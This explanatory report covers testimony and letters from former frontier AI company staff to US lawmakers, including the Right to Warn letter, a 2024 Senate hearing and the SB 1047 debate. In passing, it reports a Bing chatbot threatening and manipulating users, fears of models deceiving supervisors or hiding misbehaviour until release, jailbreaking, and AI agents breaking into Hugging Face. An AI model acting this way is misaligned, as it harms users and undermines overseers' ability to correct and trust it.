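# Testimony and letters to lawmakers by former employees of frontier AI companies

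## Who has spoken to lawmakers, and in what forms?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2024, people who have worked for them have taken their concerns to public officials in the United States. Some have testified before Senate subcommittees or the New York City Council. Others signed letters about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have set safety duties for developers of the largest models, or wrote to two state attorneys general about OpenAI's plan to change its corporate structure.

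These people include more than former OpenAI staff. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024), the page for its 17 September 2024 hearing on "insiders' perspectives", lists four witnesses, of whom only William Saunders had been an OpenAI employee. Helen Toner had served on the company's nonprofit board from 2021, according to TechTarget's report on the hearing. Margaret Mitchell came from Google and David Evan Harris from Meta. Later witnesses include Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, and Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher who resigned from Anthropic that September. Some letter signers still had their jobs. The broader term "insider" covers both employees and board members.

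### What led insiders to speak

OpenAI began as a nonprofit research lab, and the nonprofit's board kept control of the business it later created. In November 2023 the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned five days later and most of the old board left. According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, the vast majority of employees had threatened to quit unless he returned, and a more commercial OpenAI appealed to them partly because their equity would be worth millions of dollars.

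The board had been the main internal check on the company's management, and some staff lost confidence in that check. Carroll Wainwright, who worked on alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend), left in June 2024 and said that his faith in the nonprofit structure had "significantly waned". His remark appears in *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies.

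Others had resigned before him. Saunders left in February 2024 after three years at the company, where he had worked on the Superalignment team, which sought ways to control AI systems more capable than people. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and safety for two years with a focus on forecasting, announced his departure in April. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever quit in May, followed by Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team.

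A dispute over exit agreements then made these departures a public matter. OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, which vests (becomes the employee's own) after a period of service. On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that banned them for life from criticising the company, and even from admitting that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all of their vested equity.

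The ban on mentioning the agreement helps explain why outsiders learned of it so late. AIWI traces the threat to equity to 2017. Kokotajlo declined to sign, and on 11 May 2024 he confirmed in a comment on the online forum LessWrong that the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at between $1.7 million and $2 million. He added that he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined, a qualification that bears on what former staff have since told officials. Someone free of a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticism, can still be bound by a confidentiality agreement, which forbids disclosing company information.

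OpenAI backed down within a week. Altman wrote that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have existed, and that he had not known about it. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* includes his statement and Vox's follow-up, which cast doubt on his claim that he had not known. According to AIWI's summary, Vox reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had known about the provisions and approved them.

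On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled, and would not cancel, any vested units, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company also released past staff from the ban on criticism, except where the promise was mutual, and removed the language from its exit papers. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress caused. The release as reported covered disparagement and did not change the duty of confidentiality. It is also hard to tell how many people were released. A LessWrong post cited by AIWI suggests that more than 500 people may have signed, and AIWI counts five who have publicly confirmed their release.

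Like OpenAI, Anthropic had such terms in its standard severance agreements. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce those already signed.

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). The letter argued that AI companies hold much non-public information about the dangers of their systems and have only weak obligations to share it with governments. Employees could fill the gap, it said, but confidentiality agreements restricted what they could say. Ordinary whistleblower laws gave little help because they protect people who report illegal acts, and no law yet covered many of the risks. The signers also doubted that "bespoke structures of corporate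 governance" would suffice. They named no company there, but the phrase seems to allude to OpenAI's board and the events of November 2023.

They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company makes and enforces no agreement that bars criticism over risk, and does not punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
2. It provides a verifiably anonymous channel through which current and former staff can reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
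3. It supports open criticism, and lets staff raise risk-related concerns with those bodies and with the public as long as trade secrets stay protected.
4. It does not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signers qualified the last of these by accepting that an employee should try an adequate anonymous channel, once one exists, before going public.

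Eleven of the thirteen signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI, and two at Google DeepMind. Five were still employed there when they signed. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind used his own name, while four current and two former OpenAI employees signed anonymously. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed on the need for rigorous debate and already ran an anonymous hotline for staff. Google did not answer requests for comment. Platformer found the charges lacking in detail, and pointed out that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying *New York Times* article concerned Microsoft's release of a version of GPT-4 in Bing, which Microsoft denied at the time. The letter does not describe any incident that anyone could check, but its purpose was to win permission to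 speak. Platformer acknowledged that the agreements might explain the missing detail.

### The forms a former employee can use

The Right to Warn letter went to companies, which could ignore it. Public officials have powers that companies must take into account, and those powers vary considerably by office.

**Sworn oral testimony** goes to a legislative committee, whose members can question the witness, compel other people to appear or produce documents, and draft bills based on what they hear. Committees leave much of this power unused. Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee, said it invited Altman to a hearing on 30 September 2026 about attacks by AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own), and that he declined (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Three weeks earlier, Hawley had sent Altman 16 questions and a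 demand for records about a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* gives the deadline as 1 October.

City councils have similar powers on a smaller scale. Before its hearing of 5 October 2026, the New York City Council issued subpoenas, which are legal orders to appear. Kokotajlo and Turner testified under subpoena, while Coxon came voluntarily, as Gioino (2026) reports in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*. xAI, now also known as SpaceXAI, received a subpoena but did not attend, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (2026).

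Witnesses at a hearing do not necessarily take an oath. dpa-AFX reported that the representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testified under oath in New York, but did not say whether the former employees who spoke on the same day did so too. The prepared remarks that Saunders and Kokotajlo published after their Senate appearances don't show whether they were sworn in, because any oath would come before a witness starts to read. It is safer to treat "testified" and "testified under oath" as separate claims.

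**A written statement** goes to the same committee and is usually longer than the speech. The committee can publish it with the hearing papers and follow up with written questions for the record. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) reproduces a five-minute talk and refers readers to a fuller text that the Senate committee hosts. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) instead submitted his spoken remarks for a Senate hearing and appended the Right to Warn letter, which is an appeal to companies.

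**A letter to a legislature or governor** usually concerns a particular bill. Legislators can amend, pass or reject the bill, and a governor can sign or veto it, as Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Such letters are unsworn, and nobody cross-examines the signers. Many people can easily sign one, including current employees of the companies concerned.

**A letter to an attorney general** goes to a state's chief law officer, who can investigate, go to court and hold a charity to its stated purposes. Former OpenAI staff wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware because of that last power. OpenAI planned to turn the business its nonprofit controlled into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' interests. An attorney general can seek conditions on such a change without waiting for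 a new law.

Legislators or their staff can use what they hear in a **private briefing** to shape questions and bills. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) describes one scheduled for 16 September 2026 and open to senators of both parties. The planned speakers were Hinton, who had left Google in 2023; the physicist Max Tegmark; and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack.

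Closed meetings with lawmakers can leave the public without a full record of what was said. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" for senators, and the Senate released no comprehensive account of them, as Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) complain in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*. Both had objected to the format at the time, so they are not neutral judges of its results. Still, the missing record makes it hard to check what a speaker claimed.

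Insiders have also gone to regulators. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces federal securities law, that the company's agreements illegally stopped staff from warning the authorities. AIWI found no public indication of whether the commission acted.

### The main episodes

The table leaves out private briefings and complaints to regulators. "Unconfirmed" means that an oath is possible but not established for the witnesses named.

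| Date | Speakers or signers | Addressee | Form | Sworn? | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June 2024 | Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | AI companies | Open letter | No | Freedom to warn about AI risks |
| 2024, before the September veto | Insiders from AI companies | California legislators and governor | Open letters | No | SB 1047 |
| 17 September 2024 | Helen Toner, Margaret Mitchell, William Saunders, David Evan Harris | Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law | Oral testimony and written statements | Unconfirmed | Oversight of AI developers |
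| 2025 | Former OpenAI staff and others | Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Open letters | No | OpenAI's restructuring |
| 30 September 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Senate Homeland Security Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census | Oral testimony and written statement | Unconfirmed | Attacks by AI agents; automation of AI research |
| 5 October 2026 | Jacob Coxon, Daniel Kokotajlo, Alex Turner | New York City Council, all 51 members | Oral testimony | Unconfirmed | Package of city AI bills |

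The same few people appear repeatedly, so there are fewer independent witnesses than appearances. Kokotajlo, for example, helped to organise the Right to Warn letter, and in 2026 he testified in two places within six days, using some of the same phrases in both.

Their current jobs also matter. Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, and told the Senate he had left OpenAI partly to speak more freely. Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, another former OpenAI employee who signed the 2024 letter, have since joined Anthropic, according to AIWI. An official hearing an account of OpenAI from either of them would want to know that he now works for its closest rival, though that does not make the account false.

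## What did the witnesses tell the Senate in September 2024?

On the afternoon of 17 September 2024, four insiders testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was then its senior Republican. They had announced the session five days earlier as the subcommittee's sixth AI hearing of that Congress, according to PublicNow (2024). Company executives, including Altman, had testified at previous hearings. Hawley said those executives always seemed to have a large financial interest in what they said, and that the new panel had less of one. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024), a lightly edited record of the session, shows that Blumenthal put all four witnesses under oath.

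Saunders had joined OpenAI's alignment team before it became Superalignment. Toner served on the company's board for two and a half years but was never an employee. During that time she worked full-time at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre she had helped to found. She told the senators that she also drew on her contacts with researchers and executives across the industry.

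Harris and Mitchell had worked at other companies, mostly on other problems. Harris, a sociologist by training, worked at Facebook and its parent Meta from 2018 to 2023, on teams handling election interference and responsible AI. By 2024 he was teaching at the University of California, Berkeley, and advising a civil society group that promotes technology bills in the state. Mitchell, a computer scientist, moved from Microsoft to Google in 2016 and started its Ethical AI team. At the time of the hearing she was chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, but she testified in a personal capacity.

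The Senate Judiciary Committee's witness list included nobody who then worked for a frontier AI developer, so no one could contradict the witnesses on the spot. Executives had testified at earlier hearings, which partly answers a complaint about balance. Still, these witnesses had their own interests. Toner had belonged to the board that dismissed Altman, and Harris was waiting for California's governor to sign two bills on election deepfakes that he had helped write. Blumenthal also said that all four had left their companies over safety, which went further than their testimony did. Saunders gave that reason himself, but Mitchell and Harris did not explain in the hearing why they had left Google and Meta.

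### Security and release dates at OpenAI

Saunders's most specific charge was that, for long periods while he worked at OpenAI, weaknesses in access controls would have let him or hundreds of colleagues steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. (He wrote "engineers" in his prepared text but said "employees" when he spoke.) He did not claim that anyone had taken a model, and he gave no dates or technical details. He feared above all that a foreign government would steal a powerful system before its developer understood how dangerous it was.

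He linked the weak security to a company goal called "maintaining research velocity". He said OpenAI was reluctant to adopt more secure systems if they gave researchers extra work or slowed them down.

He said the same hurry shaped product releases. The company would tell customers when it would ship and only then decide how much safety work to do, with office politics playing a part in the decision. Toner (2024) described a similar pattern in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*. She wrote that launch dates at some companies determine how much safety work staff can do, and asked readers to imagine rocket launches planned that way. At the hearing, she spoke of safety teams that receive a product a couple of weeks before launch and have to do what they can, but added that she had no specific incident at OpenAI in mind.

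Her written statement also says that her time on the board taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". Blumenthal asked what lay behind the sentence. Toner was still under confidentiality obligations, and she answered with two cases that the press had already reported:

- OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, meant to coordinate safety when Microsoft used OpenAI's models. In the board's early days, Microsoft released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without its approval. This appears to be the release that Kokotajlo had complained about in June.
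- OpenAI launched GPT-4o, the model behind its new voice assistant, one day before a Google event that might have upstaged it. People inside the company worried that it had not fully carried out the safety commitments it had made beforehand. Toner had left the board by then.

Saunders also described the end of the Superalignment team. Developers train current models by having people reward them when they appear to do the right thing. He doubted that this would work on a system that could find new ways to manipulate its supervisors or hide misbehaviour until after release. The team's job was to find a better method, and he said its members had to work out their approach as they went along. Its leaders and many of its key researchers resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed, and by September the team no longer existed.

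Jan Leike, who had led it and managed Saunders, had written publicly that OpenAI was not on course to solve these problems. Blumenthal read this out and asked the panel whether they agreed. Saunders did, and explained what the company was not ready for. First, it would have to guard a dangerous model well enough that nobody could steal it while staff were still finding out what it could do. Then it would need a way to offer the model to the many people with good uses for it without helping the few who wanted a biological weapon. That problem was unsolved because users could still talk any existing system out of its restrictions, a practice known as jailbreaking. Finally, OpenAI would need a way to supervise models that might be smarter than the people in charge of them.

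Saunders thought it plausible that a company could build AGI in as little as three years, although significant gaps remained. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. As evidence, he cited OpenAI's o1 model, announced a few days before the hearing. In high school he had trained for years for an international computer science competition, and he said the new system had gone from failing to qualify for it to winning a gold medal. He said o1 was also the first system to show steps towards biological weapons risk, since it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. He credited OpenAI with pioneering some of the tests that detect such abilities, but said it had repeatedly put speed of deployment ahead of rigour.

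At the close of the hearing, Blumenthal invited predictions. Saunders put the odds at 10% or higher that a system capable of causing a catastrophe would exist in roughly three years, or around September 2027. He was estimating the chance that such a system would exist, not the chance that it would cause a disaster. He also said that it would probably take longer, and that many people inside OpenAI talked in similar terms.

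He expected OpenAI to reply that it was improving, but said that he and other staff who had resigned doubted it would be ready in time. TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy* reports his charges without a comment from the company. At the hearing, Toner came closest to defending OpenAI. She told Hawley that the terms Altman had used before the subcommittee in 2023 could accurately describe the company's testing, but she was concerned about who decides how much testing is enough, and under what pressures. She approved of the idea behind OpenAI's preparedness framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, but said the company had since moved the respected expert who ran the preparedness team to another role.

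Hawley then asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public. Toner gave a more cautious answer than Saunders, saying it depended on how fast the research progressed. She had serious concerns if the company's most aggressive forecasts were right, and somewhat fewer if they were wrong.

### Why safety staff lose arguments inside companies

Harris said both teams he had worked on at Meta were gone. He said that trust and safety teams, which deal with abuse on a company's platforms, had shrunk dramatically across the industry in two years, while secrecy had grown. When Blumenthal asked whether this was true of every company, Harris cited an outside study attached to his statement and reports that Elon Musk had let go 81% of Twitter's staff after buying it. The one exception Harris had seen himself was TikTok, which had been hiring many of the people other companies let go.

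Even where such teams survive, their members find it hard to advance. Early in Harris's time at Facebook, an acquaintance told him to expect trouble showing "impact" in performance reviews, because success on a team like his meant that nothing happened. He had also heard of staff who had to show that their work had reduced the number of public relations emergencies. Mitchell also said that people who work on safety and ethics are promoted more slowly than their peers, so fewer of them reach positions from which they could change how a company works.

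Mitchell (2024), in *Written Testimony*, recalls that Google's promotions and raises pushed employees to "launch" as much as possible. She and her colleagues therefore invented model cards, documents that describe what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups of people. Employees could launch a card and get credit for writing it. By 2024 model cards were common across the industry, but they did not give safety staff much say over products. Mitchell told the senators that companies benefit from having responsible AI teams they can mention to senators, but usually leave those teams out of critical decisions about how to develop the technology.

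Employees at several companies had told Toner they wanted outside rules they could point to when they were under market pressure to hurry. Harris thought competition would defeat a company's good intentions anyway. He gave the example of Facebook, which in 2018 set out to show fewer viral videos and more posts from friends and family. TikTok drew users away with viral videos, and Meta was now trying to win them back with Reels, which offers essentially the same kind of video. He had heard that people at two or more of the largest technology companies compared the firms to people running from a bear, with the regulator as the bear. The bear catches only the slowest runner, so a company is safe as long as some other company does worse.

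Harris's experience in California made him doubt that legislation would easily escape these pressures. He said that lobbyists, sometimes working through industry groups, would bring legislators late requests to replace "shall" with "may", which turns a duty into an option. Groups that sponsor bills are also told that an ambitious bill will not pass, so they weaken it, sometimes over many rounds. Harris named no company or bill. He contrasted the lobbying with many chief executives' public requests for regulation, and joked that the executives' lobbyists might be automated and running an old version of the software.

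### What developers do not know about their own models

Mitchell testified mainly that AI companies prioritize quantity when they collect training data and seldom study what is in it, and that the science of how data shape a model's behavior is still immature. She compared this to baking a cake without a recipe or any idea of what each ingredient does.

She herself had become alarmed in 2015, when she was a researcher at Microsoft. She gave her system photographs of a huge explosion at an oil storage terminal that had wounded dozens of people, and it generated a comment about how great the scene was. It did so because its training data was biased towards positive sentiment.

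Mitchell proposed controlled experiments in which researchers would alter the training data, measure how the model's behaviour changes, and repeat the tests as the model grows. They could then predict many harms before release. For instance, if the data include pictures of children, the model can probably produce pictures of children. She said that she had developed ways to search datasets for problematic content, but that nobody in the industry had shown much interest.

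Her written statement extends the same approach to the rest of development. Before building a system, a company would ask who is meant to use it, who else might use it and whom it might affect, then consider both intended and unintended uses. It would document data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment. The evaluation would need more than an overall score. If the aim is to avoid missing cancers in women, testers should break down the results by gender and measure what share of real cancers the system finds.

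She wanted the law to specify what a company must demonstrate and let its engineers choose the method. A rule that barred a model from inferring gender, for example, could prevent a developer from certifying that the model does not discriminate by gender. A company would not have to make every document public, since it could show sensitive material to independent reviewers bound by a confidentiality agreement.

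Toner agreed that the science was immature, writing that experts had no accepted method for comparing the capabilities of different models or telling how quickly the field was approaching AGI. She described current safety training as a "bandaid" that was unlikely to hold as systems became smarter. She concluded that regulation was not premature, because companies were already deploying these systems to hundreds of millions of people. The same companies often argue that the science is too immature for regulation.

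### What they asked Congress to do

Many of the witnesses' requests overlapped. The table lists what each witness asked for at the hearing and in the written statements of Toner, Mitchell and Saunders.

| Witness | Whistleblowing | Outside checks | Disclosure | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders | A contact point in government; protection for reports of risk as well as illegality | Third-party tests before and after release | Test results that developers must share | Not raised |
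| Toner | Legal channels for concerns that current law does not cover | Audits for some systems, by auditors with a federal licence | Training data, tests, internal use and incidents | Clear rules on who is responsible for harm |
| Mitchell | A government-backed body to receive disclosures | Audits, under confidentiality where necessary | Documentation at every stage of development | Recourse for people harmed by AI |
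| Harris | Not raised | Licensing and registration; more money for the US AI Safety Institute | Marks that identify AI-generated content | Companies liable for their products |

Three of the four witnesses spoke at length about whistleblowers. Like the Right to Warn signers, Toner worried about whistleblower laws that cover only illegal acts. She said someone with a concern about a new model would have to guess whether it was enough of a financial matter for the Securities and Exchange Commission to protect them. Saunders also wanted employees to know which officials would understand a technical complaint and could act on it.

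Mitchell had less faith in legal protections. Most American employment is "at will", so an employer can dismiss someone without showing cause. A company could therefore punish a whistleblower and claim another reason, which in her view made existing protections "virtually meaningless". She suggested that companies explain whistleblowing to new staff at orientation.

Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, written by an attendee who had previously worked on whistleblower protections, lists three recommendations that came up repeatedly at the hearing: whistleblower protections; research and training, including proper funding for the AI Safety Institute; and independent oversight with standardised reporting. The author's background may have influenced the decision to put whistleblower protections first, but the transcript supports the choice of topics.

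Senator Alex Padilla of California asked about outside testing. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently agreed to let the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, examine their models before and after release. Toner and Mitchell welcomed this. Toner said its value would depend on what the institute could access and when. She expected much of the testing to happen in private, so Congress would have to ask the institute how well the arrangement worked. Mitchell hoped independent tests would expose misleading claims about how well products perform, but worried that someone might pose as a researcher to misuse a model.

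Saunders favoured requirements that take effect when tests find a dangerous capability. Some companies had adopted voluntary policies like this, but no law enforced them. He thought the real test would come when a company had spent billions of dollars on a system and still had unresolved safety concerns about it, and that the company should know the rules well before then.

Blumenthal ended by asking whether regulation would hold back innovation or help China. None of the four witnesses thought it had to. Toner said that banks developed better card security when they became responsible for the cost of credit card fraud. (Princeton CITP credits this example to Harris, but the transcript shows that Toner gave it.) She also argued that China's government already regulated AI heavily, and that Chinese developers were struggling to keep up with American ones amid economic trouble and US controls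 on chip exports. Saunders thought a disaster would damage the industry far more than rules would, as Chernobyl had damaged nuclear power. Harris added that without clear rules, companies would face lawsuits under old laws and various state laws.

### Where they disagreed

Harris made the most ambitious proposals. He endorsed Blumenthal and Hawley's draft framework and saw no reason why AI should not require a licence, as law and medicine do. Toner also commended the senators' work, but she limited her own recommendations to what she called "light-touch" measures, which included licences only for auditors.

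The witnesses differed more sharply over models that anyone can download. Harris brought up Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator trained on data in which Stanford researchers had found images of child sexual abuse. Runway had removed its copy from Hugging Face, Mitchell's employer, a few weeks earlier, possibly because Harris had asked about it, but he said the platform still hosted other versions. Axios (2024) reported this criticism two days later. Harris said he respected Mitchell's research and did not expect her to answer for the company. Mitchell replied that she had not known about the problem and would like to follow up, and explained that the law makes it difficult even to search for such material.

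Harris argued that the case showed why AI laws should not exempt open models, because a developer can never take one back after releasing it. Mitchell preferred to speak of degrees of openness. A platform can ask people for personal information or proof that they have completed a training course before giving them a risky model.

The witnesses disagreed most about AGI. Toner called it the biggest gap between what insiders and the public believe. She said policymakers tended to dismiss AGI as science fiction or marketing, but many people at the companies expected it within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three. Many of them also thought it could be extremely dangerous, and she found it "jarring" that the companies did not act with matching caution. She did not know how long it would take, and she did not think lawmakers needed an exact definition, because billions of dollars were already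 going into machines that could do a growing share of human work.

Mitchell objected to the goal of building AI with human-level intelligence and told the senators that she did not know what that would mean. She also called "general purpose" a myth, a label people use when they have not specified which tasks a system can do. She would rather see developers build models for particular tasks, which they could test far more thoroughly.

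Mitchell disagreed with Saunders, arguing that even the worst outcomes, such as a model that activates weapons while giving a deceptive explanation, are most likely when the training data contain something similar. If she is right, studying the data carefully would give warning of them. Saunders feared systems that find novel ways to deceive their supervisors, which an inventory of the data might miss. Mitchell acknowledged that researchers disagree about whether models can produce things with no counterpart in their training data.

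Harris thought the senators did not need to settle when AGI would arrive. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had invited him to conferences where he met hundreds of people who had devoted their careers to preventing AI from wiping out humanity. As a sociologist, he found it hard to decide whether they were right, but they wanted much the same policies he did: liability, licensing, registration and ways to identify AI-generated content. Blumenthal agreed that the date should not matter, because abuses were already happening. The overlap in policy is useful to a legislator who needs votes from both camps, but the measures Harris listed would not by themselves oblige a company to fix the access controls that Saunders had described.

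## What did the letters on California's SB 1047 say, and who signed them?

Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in support of SB 1047 a week before the final votes in the California legislature. Both houses passed the bill at the end of August 2024. On 9 September, more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies backed it in a shorter statement. The bill, which would have required stronger access controls, was still awaiting a signature when Saunders told the US Senate about weak controls at OpenAI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

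### What the bill would have required

SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train, along with costly modified versions of them. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have required developers to protect these models against theft, be able to shut them down fully, and write a safety and security protocol before training began. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer would have to follow the protocol, publish it with sensitive parts removed, and hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical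 harm. The state's attorney general could sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations. Developers also could not stop employees from reporting a violation or an unreasonable risk of critical harm to the attorney general or the labor commissioner, or retaliate against them for doing so.

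That last protection applied even if the company had broken no law, which addressed one of the main complaints in the Right to Warn letter. It covered reports to two state offices but not to journalists or the public. The bill alone would not have stopped a company from asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it in public.

### OpenAI's case for federal rules

OpenAI came out against the bill on 21 August, a week before the Assembly voted. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener and sent copies to other legislators and Newsom. The letter, OpenAI (2024), supports the goal of developing frontier models safely but argues that only the federal government should regulate them.

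Kwon's most developed argument was that national security risks from chemical, biological and nuclear threats should be managed by federal bodies with the relevant expertise, such as the defence and intelligence agencies and the new AI Safety Institute. He said that states trying to do the same work would compete for the same few specialists and leave every agency weaker. He also warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and that engineers would leave California. In support, he cited Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, who feared that companies would incorporate elsewhere "or simply not release models in California". He thought states could usefully pass laws on deepfakes and bias in hiring, and help to build data centres and power plants.

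The point about expertise has some merit, since California would have had to set up a nine-member board and require a state agency to update the computing thresholds every year. But the bills in Congress that Kwon cited as evidence of federal progress were much more modest. He said one gave congressional backing to the AI Safety Institute, another widened access to AI research resources, and a third supported education about AI. By his description, none would have set safety duties for developers.

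Senator Scott Wiener replied the same day in a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), saying that the company's letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". This is nearly right. Kwon objected to the safety protocols, the attorney general's powers and the new board, but only because a state would be in charge of them, and he did not call any of the duties unworkable.

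Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter, but doubted that it would. He said that California would never have passed its data privacy law if it had followed OpenAI's reasoning. He thought that testing models for catastrophic abilities could only help national security, and cited endorsements from a retired Air Force general and a former assistant secretary of defence. He also dismissed the idea that companies would leave California, because the bill applied to any company doing business there. The bill's definition of a developer does not require the developer to be based in the state, although Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* later reported that the bill covered only developers based there.

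### The August letter

Saunders and Kokotajlo addressed their letter of 22 August, *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), to Newsom, Senate leader Mike McGuire and Assembly leader Robert Rivas. They wrote that they had joined OpenAI to make its systems safe and had resigned because they lost trust that it would develop them "safely, honestly, and responsibly". They said they were disappointed but not surprised that OpenAI lobbied against SB 1047. The campaign for the bill posted the same text, dated 23 August, as *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024).

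They gave five reasons for the public not to trust OpenAI, most of them with links to press reports:

- OpenAI had used its exit agreements to silence departing staff.
- GPT-4 went out too early in India, in breach of the company's internal safety procedures.
- OpenAI supplied technology for the Bing chatbot, which then threatened users and tried to manipulate them.
- OpenAI claimed to have strict internal security despite a major breach and other security concerns, and fired a colleague partly for raising such concerns.
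- Prominent safety researchers had left, including co-founders, and Jan Leike had said on his way out that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Saunders and Kokotajlo accepted that none of these incidents had caused a catastrophe. They said this was because nobody had yet built a truly dangerous system, and that companies did not have processes that could handle one.

SB 1047 would have dealt with only some of what they described. The bill required a developer to follow its protocol as written, so releasing a covered model without completing a required step would have been illegal. The developer would also have had 72 hours to report the theft of a covered model or unauthorised access to it. An employee it fired for taking a security concern to the attorney general could have asked a court to intervene. But a threatening chatbot falls far short of the bill's definition of critical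 harm, and the bill could not have stopped researchers from resigning. The five charges work better as support for the general claim that OpenAI did not reliably keep its safety promises than as a list of problems the bill would have solved.

The rest of the letter mostly answers OpenAI's objections. Saunders and Kokotajlo called existing federal efforts "woefully inadequate" because they did not protect whistleblowers and would not stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. They thought California could not wait for Congress because, they said, its members had openly refused to pass meaningful AI regulation. If Congress did act later, its law could override the state's, since the bill included a clause that gave way to federal law. They also argued that OpenAI had already agreed to most of the bill's requirements in voluntary commitments to the White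 House and at an international summit in Seoul, and that the bill would add a duty to show the public that the company was keeping those commitments, with consequences if it was not. They called the predicted exodus from California "contrived", since OpenAI had said much the same about the European Union's AI Act and had not left.

Much of this repeats what Wiener had said a day earlier. Saunders and Kokotajlo went further in accusing OpenAI of bad faith. Their time at the company supports that accusation less than it might seem, because both had left months before Kwon wrote his letter and they did not claim inside knowledge of how OpenAI had decided to oppose the bill. They relied instead on Altman's public record, writing that he had asked Congress for regulation and that now that "actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it".

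That contrast is awkward for OpenAI, but a company can sincerely make a voluntary promise and still object to a law that enforces it with audits and fines. Under SB 1047, a court could have decided after a disaster whether the developer had taken reasonable care. In a letter to the Assembly, a coalition of business groups including the Computer & Communications Industry Association complained that developers would face significant liability for failing to guarantee against harmful uses of their models (CCIA (2024)). "Guarantee" is too strong, because the bill required reasonable care and excluded harms to which the model had not materially contributed. Still, nobody could say in advance what reasonable care would mean for a technology this new.

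The answer about companies leaving is also incomplete. A law that applies to everyone who does business in California gives a company little reason to move its headquarters, but it could give the company a reason to keep a new model out of the state, which Lofgren had also warned about.

### The comparison with Anthropic

Saunders and Kokotajlo cited Anthropic as an example of how a company should behave. It had raised specific concerns, asked for changes, and then concluded that the bill was probably beneficial on balance and that complying with it was "feasible". They disagreed with some of the changes.

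Those changes made the bill easier on developers. Brice (2024) writes in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that Anthropic's involvement led to amendments under which a company would be punished only if its model harmed the public. The final text was slightly stricter, since it also allowed penalties for an imminent threat. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California's AI Safety Bill*, another August amendment required only a "statement of compliance" from developers, instead of having them certify their compliance under penalty of perjury.

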